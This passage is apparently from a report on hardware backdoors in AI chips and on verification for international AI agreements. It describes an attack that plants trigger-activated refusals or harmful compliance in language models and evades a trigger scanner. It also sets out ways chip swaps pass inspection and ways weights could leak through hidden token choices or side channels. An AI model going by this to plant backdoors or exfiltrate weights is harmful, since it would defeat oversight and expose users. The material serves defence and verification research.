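No hardware trojan has been publicly confirmed in a deployed AI accelerator, and confirmed cases are scarce for chips of any kind. *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, notes a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances". In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of the design-software company Siemens EDA also says that no malicious implants have been openly documented. He calls this "the party line" and adds that hardware companies are much more tight-lipped than software companies.

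Amgain and colleagues are more willing to speak of precedents. They cite a backdoor that researchers reported in a military-grade FPGA in 2012 and a successful attack on the module that protects the start-up of Cisco's network equipment. Neither is a conclusive precedent, because finding a hidden way into a chip doesn't reveal who put it there or why, and in the Cisco case researchers exploited a vulnerability rather than a planted circuit. They too acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents involving AI accelerators.

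The public silence about such trojans may be only weak evidence that none are in use. Takshashila attributes it partly to the extreme difficulty of detecting a well-designed backdoor. If someone puts the chance that such a trojan is in use somewhere at 10%, and thinks the public would have had a 10% chance of hearing about it, then hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 9%. A better reason to doubt that one is in use is that most attackers have easier options. Someone who can get into a device to program a trojan can often tamper with its software instead, and needs the trojan only if the victim checks the software carefully.

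### Language models and datacentre GPUs

Both demonstrations used image classifiers, which are tiny by today's standards and only pick one label from a list. A language model writes long answers that depend on the prompt, so a chip can't produce a convincing one just by raising a single score. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), from the same two universities, describes an attack that avoids this problem. It puts the attacker's response into the model's weights and ties it to a pattern of internal values that ordinary text is very unlikely to produce. When the chip detects the trigger, it supplies that pattern once, and the model writes the rest by itself. The trigger can even be a word in the model's own answer, so checking users' prompts won't always find it.

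They tried to make models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or express dislike of a topic. The table gives some of the success rates when the trigger was present.

| Model | Attacker's aim | With the rigged chip | On clean hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful requests | 82.0% | 0.0% |
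| Llama-2-70B | Refuse harmless requests | 91.5% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2-70B | Comply with harmful requests | 78.2% | 10.1% |

The figures on clean hardware are mostly close to those for an unedited model. The unedited Qwen model refused 3.9% of the same requests, and the unedited Llama-2-7B refused 3.4%. A recent scanner that tries to recover triggers from a model's weights failed on every edited model in the tests. After trusted redeployment, this attack leaves a more awkward problem than HAMLOCK does. The copy on the clean chip contains both the attacker's response and the signal for the trigger, and an inspector can read every byte of both, but no known prompt produces the response.

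The size of the model doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. Warnecke and colleagues found the same with a face-recognition model whose last layer has more than ten million weights. Five changes were enough in tests they ran before trying it on a chip. But Amgain, Paria and colleagues added their circuit to only one chip design, which runs a language model with 260,000 parameters. The results for models with billions of parameters must therefore come from simulating the chip's interference.

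None of these studies tested an attack on a datacentre GPU. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists trojans in GPUs and TPUs among the threats to AI systems, but bases this on earlier research rather than any incident. HAMLOCK excludes GPUs because its attack targets custom chips for small devices. GPUs may still be vulnerable, but the results can't be applied to them directly.

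A GPU is probably harder to attack, for two reasons. First, a trojan that finds its target by memory location works only if the weights are in the same place each time. Datacentre operators update their software, replace models and spread large models over many chips, any of which could move the weights. Second, the attacker needs the weights in advance to prepare the substitutes, and would have to steal them unless the model is open-weight and can be downloaded.

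A malicious GPU maker would face fewer of these problems than a saboteur in a factory. Amgain and colleagues consider general-purpose accelerators that run many models, and argue that an attacker who controls the compiler can steer the relevant neurons to the rigged part of the chip. GPU makers could conceivably do this, because they supply much of the software that runs on their chips, including compilers. A trusted party could make such steering harder by rebuilding the running code with its own tools. But it would still need GPUs or similar accelerators to run a large model, and might have to buy them from the company it was worried about.

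## Inspecting chips for hidden changes

A trusted party that has to buy accelerators from a company it doubts can take at least some of them apart. *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018), written after several countries had banned equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, examines whether a buyer can verify electronics from a vendor it doesn't trust. Lysne concluded that understanding a modern complex chip down to the effect of every logic gate is "practically impossible". Engineers often say that any chip can be reverse engineered given sufficient resources, but he replied that this depends entirely on how much is "sufficient". A chip could by then hold hundreds of millions of gates, each of which performs one trivial operation, such as giving a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. What the chip does depends on how the gates interact, and no mature method existed for working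 back from the gates to a description a person could follow.

It is easier for inspectors to show that the chip matches its drawings, because they can notice differences without understanding the circuit. Baker and colleagues build a more hopeful case on this. An appendix to their study of international agreements describes how a verifier could check chips even if it trusted neither the factory nor the designer.

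### From the chip back to the drawings

Chip designers write code in a hardware description language. Software turns the code into a *netlist*, which lists the gates and the connections between them, and then into a *layout*, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. The factory builds the chip from the layout, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wiring above them. Modern chips have up to 100 layers.

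An inspection goes through these stages in reverse:

1. The inspector picks chips at random and removes their layers one at a time, by grinding and etching. She photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope, which can show details only nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide.
2. Software stitches the pictures together and compares them with the layout. A difference may mean that somebody changed the chip after the designer had finished, or only that there was dirt on it.
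3. She checks that the layout corresponds to the netlist, with nothing added.
4. She checks the design itself for backdoors, because the designer may have put one there.

The chip industry already uses much of this procedure to investigate faults and patent disputes. The inspector can match the layout to the netlist by extracting the circuit from her pictures, or by rerunning the designer's software and checking whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different result each time and can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design. They list matching a scanned layout to its code as an open research problem.

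Searching a chip design for backdoors is easier in one respect than searching a model, because people wrote the design's code. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* describes a tool called FANCI that looks for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output. The wires that detect a backdoor's trigger tend to be like this, because triggers are rare. To test a wire, FANCI sets the circuit's other inputs at random, say 10,000 times, and each time checks whether flipping the wire between 0 and 1 changes the output. If the output changes $m$ times, the wire's *control value* is about $m/10{,}000$.

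In a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, each input has a control value of one half. In a circuit that detects one particular 32-bit number, flipping an input bit changes the output only if the other 31 bits match, which happens in one setting out of $2^{31}$, or about two billion. FANCI would almost certainly record a control value of zero and flag the wire.

In tests on 18 benchmark circuits, FANCI flagged at least one wire of every backdoor. Fewer than 1% of its results were false alarms, except on the smallest circuit, where about 8% were. Lysne gives a proof that no general procedure can detect malicious functionality. FANCI avoids this problem by flagging rarely used circuitry and leaving a person to judge whether it is malicious. It isn't designed to catch backdoors that are active much of the time, and it needs the supplier's code. Baker and colleagues expect disclosure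 to be an obstacle, though they suggest it may harm suppliers less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips.

### Forty changes in four chips

Few researchers have both a finished chip and its layout, so public tests of methods for comparing the two are rare. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reported a test on four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research. The chips were made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre manufacturing processes, where a smaller number means smaller and denser circuits. Moos couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered their layouts (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). His colleagues then had to find where each chip differed from its altered layout, without knowing what to look for or where.

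Such chips consist largely of *standard cells*, ready-made blocks from a library that each carry out a small logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps. For each chip, Moos made ten changes to the layout. Four replaced a working cell with filler, so that the chip seemed to contain a cell an attacker had added. The other six replaced a working cell with a different one.

The team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Where the layout showed filler, their software looked for *vias*, small vertical contacts that show up as bright dots in working cells. It compared each of the remaining cells with a reference picture of the same cell type.

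| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours at the microscope | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. They found every added cell, even at 28 nanometres. This counts against the HAMLOCK designers' argument that physical tests will miss a hidden circuit because it is small. But HAMLOCK's attacker supplies the chip and could also put the circuit into the layout, in which case the comparison would find no difference.

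All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues thought sharper pictures or better software might have caught them. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a hair or speck of dust on this chip can hide a whole row of cells.

In other ways the test was easier than a real inspection would be. Moos made his changes at random positions, whereas an attacker would choose them. The pictures covered only one layer, so a change to the wiring above it would not have shown. The area was also tiny, at 0.962 square millimetres for the 28-nanometre chip. The largest datacentre GPUs measure about 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, photographing one layer of one GPU would take

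$$\frac{800}{0.962} \times 36\ \text{hours} \approx 30{,}000\ \text{hours},$$

or nearly three and a half years on a single microscope. A current GPU also has much finer details, so it would need sharper pictures and more of them.

Baker and colleagues answer that inspectors can work in parallel. They can strip each of many identical chips down to a different layer and photograph all the layers at once. They could also use many electron beams at the same time, and some machines in chip production use 260,000. These methods take more equipment and destroy more chips. Another shortcut is to scan only the most important parts, such as the module that protects the chip's secret keys. That may be enough for attestation, but it is less useful for trusted redeployment, because a circuit that swaps a model's weights would be elsewhere on the chip.

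### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used pictures the Bochum team had published three years earlier to examine whether a better microscope would have solved the problem. They compared pairs of cells that have the same width but different functions, since an attacker can exchange these without disturbing the cells around them. To keep dirt and noise out of the comparison, they combined 50 pictures of each type of cell into one map of its vias. They then laid the two maps over each other and calculated the fraction of vias that coincided. If 12 out of 16 match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

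Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair each at 40 and 90 nanometres. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. In nearly all of these pairs, the two cells do opposite things. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on as a 1. Some inverters and buffers at 28 nanometres have vias in identical places, so a sharper picture of the vias would do little to distinguish them.

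Better software did help with Moos's original changes. Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first search had missed, presumably because his random changes included no perfect look-alikes. False alarms fell to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip and to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misidentified bright specks as vias. Moos also co-wrote this second study, so it wasn't a blind test like the first.

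To show what an attacker could do with look-alikes, they altered the layout of Ibex, a small processor core based on the open RISC-V standard. A processor normally lets only trusted software, such as the operating system, use certain memory and settings. They made this permission check always succeed by swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the protection of the start-up process. They didn't have to move any wires, because the new cells' connections exactly match those of the cells they replaced.

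This backdoor exists only as a layout. The researchers did not manufacture or photograph the altered processor, but inferred from existing pictures of the same cells that it would pass inspection. The inference is stronger at 28 nanometres than at 65, where no pair matched perfectly. The backdoor also has no trigger, so it would be discovered as soon as an ordinary program tried to use forbidden memory. A backdoor that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swapped cells.

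A designer can defend against this by telling the design software not to use cells that have look-alikes. If an attacker then inserted one of those cells, it would replace a cell that looks different, and the microscope would show the change. For the 28-nanometre processor, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which added little overhead: 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power. But the cells have to be excluded before manufacture, so this doesn't help a trusted party that buys finished accelerators.

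These results come from four cell libraries and one kind of image. More elaborate microscopy can reveal *doping*, the traces of other elements that control how a transistor behaves, and might distinguish some cells that look alike, but it would be expensive for a whole chip. The study also did not consider attackers who change the doping, and it assumed that the chip's designer was honest. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse still in finer generations of chips, but their main evidence for this is a single 28-nanometre library.

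### How many chips to destroy

Removing a chip's layers ruins it, so the chips that run the model are never the ones the inspector examined. She has only statistical evidence about them.

Suppose that she has 10,000 chips, that an attacker has altered 100 of them, and that she destroys 300 at random. Each altered chip has a 97% chance of escaping, so the chance that she finds at least one is about

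$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95.$$

If the attacker altered only one of 10,000 chips, an inspector who destroys 300 of them has a 3% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she would have to destroy 9,500.

These figures assume that she recognises every altered chip she examines. If dirt and poor pictures made her miss half of them at random, the 95% would fall to 78%. If the attacker had swapped in perfect look-alikes, it would fall to zero, however many chips she destroyed.

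How many chips an attacker alters depends on the method. Steffen Becker, a co-author of both microscope studies, said in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED that checking a few random chips from a batch could rule out a trojan with a high degree of probability. He is right if the attacker changed the layout or the masks, the stencils from which the factory prints its chips. Every chip in the batch then has the trojan, so inspecting one is enough to reveal it, even if it is dormant. But an inspector learns almost nothing from a few chips if someone swapped a handful of finished ones during shipping. To catch such a swap, she should choose which chips to destroy only after delivery and keep the rest under guard from then on.

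Becker considers the procedure worthwhile only if there is already a concrete suspicion. The 300 destroyed accelerators alone would cost $9 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

### Looking without destroying

A non-destructive method would let an inspector examine the same chips she plans to use. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip, but so far this has required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. According to Courbon (2019), X-ray imaging could cover a few dozen cubic micrometres, roughly a cube three or four micrometres wide, whereas ordinary delayering could cover a whole chip. Infrared light passes through silicon and needs no particle accelerator, but Dorschel and colleagues note that its resolution is limited.

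In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) scanned 28- and 20-nanometre FPGAs through the back with a laser while varying the supply voltage. Switched-on transistors reflect the light differently from switched-off ones, so the scan can show a dormant trojan without triggering it. The method could detect a change to a single logic element.

FPGAs need a method like the laser scan because their physical structure stays the same whatever circuit is loaded into them. An electron microscope could not have found the weight-swapping trojan in its demonstrated form, which ran on an FPGA. But the laser method requires comparing the suspect chip with a scan of a clean one, paused at the same point in its computation. A trusted party that doubts every chip it can buy has no clean one to scan. Krachenfels and colleagues also tested the method only on FPGAs, though they discussed chips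 with fixed circuits.

### Choosing where chips come from

Instead of inspecting chips, the trusted party can try to get them from a factory it trusts. Baker and colleagues mention the US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, however, says that making chips locally with trusted staff is inefficient and doesn't guarantee security. Thousands of engineers, often on several continents, may have access to a chip while it is being developed, and a trusted factory will still build any backdoor in the design it receives. Rival states that wanted to share a computer would also have to agree on whose factory to trust.

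Simple chips and chips made with older processes are easier to inspect. At 90 nanometres, even the first search found every change. But the 28-nanometre chip has about seven times as many cells per square millimetre, and current accelerators are denser still, so a machine built from 90-nanometre chips would be far too slow to run a large model. It could still recompute small samples of a faster machine's work. With an open design, the inspector wouldn't have to argue over disclosure, but she would still need to check what the factory built.

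Buying unpredictably helps against the attack that sampling is worst at catching, a single altered chip meant for a particular customer. Suppose the trusted party randomly picks 100 of the 10,000 chips on the market to use. An attacker who has altered one chip and can't steer it to the buyer has a 1% chance of getting it into the machine. For an even chance of getting at least one in, the attacker would have to alter about 69. If the trusted party bought another 300 chips and destroyed them in inspection, it would find at least one of the 69 about 88% of the time. In practice, few companies sell datacentre accelerators, and a large order is hard to hide. Random buying also doesn't help if the maker has altered every chip.

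The trusted party can keep checking its hardware after the purchase by running the same work on chips from unrelated suppliers and comparing the results. If two chips disagree, at least one is wrong. Baker and colleagues propose this for hardware that the verifier owns, but specify that it detects *uncoordinated* backdoors. The comparison would miss two backdoors that give the same wrong answer to the same input.

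Suppliers may be less independent than they appear. Modern chips can contain tens or hundreds of components from outside companies, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes leading accelerators for Nvidia, AMD and Google. Even without hidden changes, different types of chips can also give slightly different results, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Lysne is pessimistic about reverse engineering but considers this kind of variety, together with containment, the most promising approach. He would build systems in which no piece of hardware is trusted by everyone. Different devices would handle different information, which limits what any one of them can leak, and if a hidden command shut one down, another would take over. He acknowledges that duplication is expensive. Most existing methods also come from work on accidental faults, which affect a few parts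 at random, whereas an attacker may control many parts at once.

Containment matters because a chip can leak the model while giving correct answers, so comparing answers would not reveal the leak. The trusted party is better placed than most buyers to prevent this because it operates the machine itself. It can disconnect the machine from every network, choose all the inputs, and cut the power often. Cutting the power resets any counter the chip uses to delay its misbehavior, unless the chip has permanent memory to store the count. At a billion cycles per second, a 40-bit counter can create a delay of about 20 minutes. An inspector can study a model under these conditions for as long as she likes, but a copy that stays in service has to accept inputs from the public, and any of them could contain the trigger.

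## Shared inspection computers for agreements between states

Isolating a suspect machine works only if a trusted party runs it, and two rival states may have no party they both trust. If the United States ran a Chinese model on its own machine, China would have to assume that the United States had kept a copy, but if China ran the test, the United States would have little reason to believe the result. An agreement on what AI models may do would therefore need a computer that neither side can secretly control. Engineers in nuclear arms control have worked on a smaller version of this problem for about three decades.

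### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. A radiation detector could be used for this, because plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design that the host country wants to keep secret. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a closed box that contains the detector and a small computer and shows only a green or a red light. For this to work, the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged the light, and the host that no other information gets out.

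*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and releases only a yes or no. TRIS uses custom hardware to perform a single logical operation on a compressed version of the radiation measurement.

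In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, a country with nuclear weapons and one without them designed a barrier together. They rehearsed an inspection in Norway in 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and a cobalt source standing in for plutonium.

Even if both sides design the box, one of them will be the last to handle it alone, and could alter it then. The inspector can't take the box home afterwards to check, because it may still hold secrets from the measurement. Instead, the two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one measures the warhead and which ones she takes apart. Suppose there are ten boxes and she takes nine apart. If she can recognise a rigged box, a host who rigs one has a 90% chance of being caught and a 10% chance that she uses it for the measurement, while a host who rigs all ten is certain to be caught.

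In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried a different way to make a trustworthy inspection computer, building one around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. The people who made these chips in the 1970s also had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections, because they could not have expected the chips to be used that way decades later.

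This solution doesn't extend to AI. The 6502 runs about a million cycles per second and has no circuit for multiplication, so multiplying two small numbers takes it roughly 100 cycles. For a model that uses ten billion weights to produce each token, one token would take

$$\frac{10^{10}\ \text{multiplications} \times 100\ \text{cycles}}{10^{6}\ \text{cycles per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

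or nearly 12 days, even if the chip had enough memory. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers never managed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Unlike warheads, models are also easy to copy. Nuclear inspectors can seal a warhead and guard it from the missile to the dismantling hall, but a state can deliver one model for inspection and keep using another.

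### Four designs for AI

Baker and colleagues' trusted clusters are small groups of computers that both sides physically secure. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting a larger facility on neutral ground. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how one country could be sure that it had evaluated another's real model. Cankaya's design keeps everything in the prover's building and avoids any chip that both sides would have to trust.

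| Design | Who owns and guards the machine | What goes in | What may come out | Link to the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster (Baker and colleagues) | The verifier supplies, secures and runs it; the prover controls its surroundings | Declared models, data and code | A small, agreed amount of information | Re-running random pieces of the declared work |
| Neutral data centre (Harack and colleagues) | A neutral institution; both sides inspect and monitor it | Models, code and records of their use, plus the verifier's secret tests | A verdict, which may be a single bit | Hashes recorded in the prover's data centre |
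| Authentic evaluation (Scher and Thiergart) | The developer, using chips with attestation, or a data centre that both sides trust | The model, its running code and the evaluator's tests | Test results | Signed hashes that match in testing and in use |
| Audit room (Cankaya) | The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster; all of them stand in the prover's data centre | Random samples of recorded traffic, and whatever is needed to replay them | By default, only the hashes that passed | Hashes taken from the network cables |

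### Who controls the room

A trusted cluster resembles a room within a room. The verifier's staff operate the verifier's machines in the inner room, so the prover can't rig the test. People the prover trusts control the outer room. They make sure no cable leads out, block radio waves with a metal enclosure, search the operators as they leave and check that the screens show only what they should. Somebody could bribe these guards, but Baker and colleagues note that the prover already accepts such a risk in its own data centres.

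The verifier may want to run the work on the same kind of chip as the prover, but would then have to bring in hardware that it doesn't trust. It could instead ask the prover to convert its code for the verifier's chips, or imitate the prover's chips in software. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitation would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, in which case one second of work would take nearly three hours.

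Neither side has the advantage of running the machines in the neutral data centre. Normally, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree, and both review the code before it runs. The verifier keeps its test questions hidden from the prover, which could otherwise prepare its model to pass. The facility therefore has to protect both sides' secrets.

Automated tests will sometimes give unclear answers, and Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine the model in those cases. An assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so she would send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far outside the building. In the most sensitive cases, she might have to live in isolation for years, which they consider unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei already have a milder arrangement, in which governments examine sensitive source code in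 tightly controlled rooms.

The country that hosts the facility could seize it by force. Each side might therefore keep the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, without the other's consent. This protects the model's owner, but it also lets a prover who expects to fail destroy the evidence. The agreement would have to specify what the verifier may conclude from a sudden wipe.

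Harack and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which states train and run their models in the neutral facility. The models would then never have to leave the building for inspection, and both sides would have checked the machines that serve users. A state that left the agreement would lose access to those computers. This risk would make each state's commitment to the agreement more credible, but also make states more reluctant to move their best models there.

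### Whether it is the right model

Scher and Thiergart divide a trustworthy evaluation into three tasks: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and using tests that measure what matters. A mutually trusted data centre helps keep the secrets, but it doesn't help ensure that the right model is tested, because a state could bring in an older, harmless model however secure the data centre is.

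One solution is to require attestation of both the weights and the running code, during the evaluation and on the chips that serve users. If the signed hashes match, both ran the same files. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this could be ready in one to four years, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough.

Exact matching would also reject models from many honest developers, who often modify a model between outside testing and release. A tamper-resistant log of every change could instead show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even slight changes to a model's files can greatly alter its behaviour. The traffic-sign trojan needed only 30 altered weights, so limiting the number of changed weights would protect little against a deliberate attack.

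Harack and colleagues rely on *cryptographic commitments*. While it runs, the prover's data centre sends the verifier a stream of hashes of its models, inputs and outputs. The hashes alone reveal nothing useful. The verifier later picks some of them, and the prover must bring the matching data into the neutral facility. The prover can't substitute a more innocent file, because that file's hash wouldn't match the one already sent.

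The hash shows that the prover hasn't changed the record since the hash was made, but not that the record was true. To check that, the verifier has to re-execute the work. Baker and colleagues point out that the declaration must be *faithful*, meaning that the declared computation gives the declared output, and *unique*, meaning that the prover could not practically have produced the declaration without doing that computation. Suppose a state writes a weapons manual with a forbidden model, then declares that an approved model wrote it when instructed to "repeat this text". The replay would give the same manual, so the declaration would be faithful, but it would hide where the text came from.

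The verifier can replay a random sample of declarations instead of all of them. If one declaration in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random replays have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the total is a million or a billion. Cankaya argues that this suits a treaty, because a state that wants to stay undetected fails if it is caught once. But sampling is unlikely to catch rare violations. If a state needs only one forbidden answer among ten million, 3,000 replays have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

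Internet access causes another difficulty. Harack and colleagues warn that their method isn't enough for a model that uses the internet while it works, because the model could send data out or bring data in, and they call the resulting problems "potentially unresolvable". Most AI agents now use the internet this way. Recordings of every web page an agent received would let the verifier replay the agent's side of the exchange, but would not show what a distant server did with the agent's messages.

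None of this covers an undeclared copy in another building. Scher and Thiergart mention the speculative remedy of keeping a small part of the model, such as one layer, only in a monitored data centre. Every copy would have to contact that centre for each answer, so the verifier would know about all of them. The scheme would fail if somebody reproduced the missing part.

### Checking without a shared chip

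Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on building AI accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. In this design, a state never trusts a chip that it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspection. Each side relies on its own small devices and checks the other's.

The procedure starts at the cables around a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators. A tap copies everything that crosses the boundary and hashes it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover stores the data. The prover also computes the same hashes itself, to make sure that the tap sends out nothing else. Then:

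1. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random.
2. The prover sends the matching data into an isolated audit room in its own data centre.
3. Three small clusters in the room receive identical copies. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, replays the computation and tests whether the work broke any rules.
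5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

Replaying a large model requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to verify. Each cluster therefore pairs a fast, untrusted machine that does the arithmetic with a small, trusted device that gives it instructions and checks its answers. The trusted device sends the fast machine the inputs of a computation but not the output that the prover declared, so a rigged machine can't simply return that output. The trusted device then compares the machine's answer with the declared output, a task simple enough for a very small circuit. An earlier research prototype with a similar role needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

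The comparison would miss a backdoor that the fast machine shares with the prover's original hardware. The protection then depends on the other two clusters having unrelated chips.

The verifier's devices handle the prover's secrets and could leak them through the exact timing or brightness of their light pulses. The prover therefore passes every outgoing signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and then back into fresh light, sent at randomised times. To let the verifier check that the prover hasn't changed the message, a splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

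The simplest splitters are two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect with a microscope. The splitters, one-way optical links and metal enclosures are the only parts that both sides need to trust. Inspecting them is far easier than imaging a modern chip layer by layer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. Its "Secure Gateway Device" removes messages hidden in timing, analogue signals and the headers that direct network traffic. A later check of the hashed data could not deal with any of these. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together using a coin-flip protocol, so neither can choose the result.

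Disagreements are harder to handle because a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If states can always blame a malfunction, they face few consequences for being caught, but an agreement that treats every error as a violation will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate first and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify the details.

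### Output that nobody can explain

A machine can pass most of these checks and still leak information through its ordinary answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token and picks one partly at random. Malicious software on the server could use these choices to encode a hidden message, such as a piece of the model's weights, in text that looks normal.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate server re-run a sample of the answers and check whether the model would plausibly have produced them. This doesn't rule out hidden messages, but it limits how much information they can carry. For example, a service that produces 100 billion tokens a day could leak a one-terabyte model ($8 \times 10^{12}$ bits) in 40 days if each token carried two hidden bits. If checks cut this to 0.01 bits per token, the leak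 would take about 22 years.

The checking server has to be trustworthy, but it can be much simpler than the machines it checks. It could use ordinary processors if the sample is small, and its code doesn't have to be fast, so people can review it and watch for changes. An owner could also run several servers under separate teams, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues for exact replay, which is stricter than a statistical check. Statistical checks have to tolerate small numerical differences between the original output and the replay, so an operator could cheat within that tolerance without being detected. If the operator also records details such as the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the machine processed together, the verifier can reproduce the output exactly.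 Any mismatch then fails the check, and the operator can no longer blame it on numerical noise.

### The risk of theft

The main objection to all these designs is that bringing a model's weights to an inspector exposes them to theft. Harack and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that few, if any, institutions could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable groups, and they know of no public solution that would make the neutral data centre secure. They call the feasibility of such a facility "a major crux" for the future of AI verification.

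One reply is that the machine would be air-gapped, with no connection to the outside, and would release only tiny results. This is a strong defence against the theft of a whole model. If the inspector learned one bit from each of a million checks a day, and somehow used every bit to steal weights, copying a one-terabyte model would still take more than 20,000 years.

Small secrets are much harder to protect. A cryptographic key may be only 256 bits long, and the answer to a question such as "did this model train on military data?" is a single bit. The prover can reduce the danger by reading the test program in advance and allowing it to run the model but not to read individual weights. But a malicious device can still leak a bit by failing on purpose, because outside observers will notice that no result has arrived. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of failures,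 after which they would investigate.

Data can also leak across an air gap. Harack and colleagues note that detailed measurements of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can carry data out of a machine even when its memory is encrypted. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. The audit room therefore needs stricter shielding than the rest of the data centre. This is affordable because the room may contain only three racks.

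An air gap also makes the facility harder to monitor. The cameras and sensors that detect tampering have to send their data to someone, and each connection they use is another way information could leak.

Another option is to erase or destroy the copy after the inspection. The verifier can test an erasure by filling the machine's memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. If the data fills all the space, nothing else can remain. Cankaya estimates that the test takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of accelerators and hours for the group's solid-state drives. Drives may also have spare capacity that the test can't reach. Destroying the hardware is more certain, but at $30,000 per accelerator, the chips in one 72-chip rack would cost over $2 million. Destruction also leaves nothing to re-examine if the two sides later dispute the result.

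These replies protect the weights better than they protect smaller secrets, and they rely on guards and operators following the rules. The added risk also depends on where the inspection takes place. With Cankaya's audit room, the model never leaves the owner's building, even encrypted. But a country with many data centres would need many audit rooms, each containing devices from a rival state. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared facilities would be safer.

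### Why attestation has lost ground

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if chips could reliably report what they were running, which is called attestation. Scher and Thiergart's matching hashes depend on it. Harack and colleagues propose two methods for recording a data centre's work, one using attestation and the other using network hardware.

The weak point is the private key inside the chip. A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, and the verifier infers that the signer was an honest chip. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false statement about any software, using a machine with no protections. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion owns the chip and has unlimited time to open the case, tap the connection to the memory or disturb the power supply.

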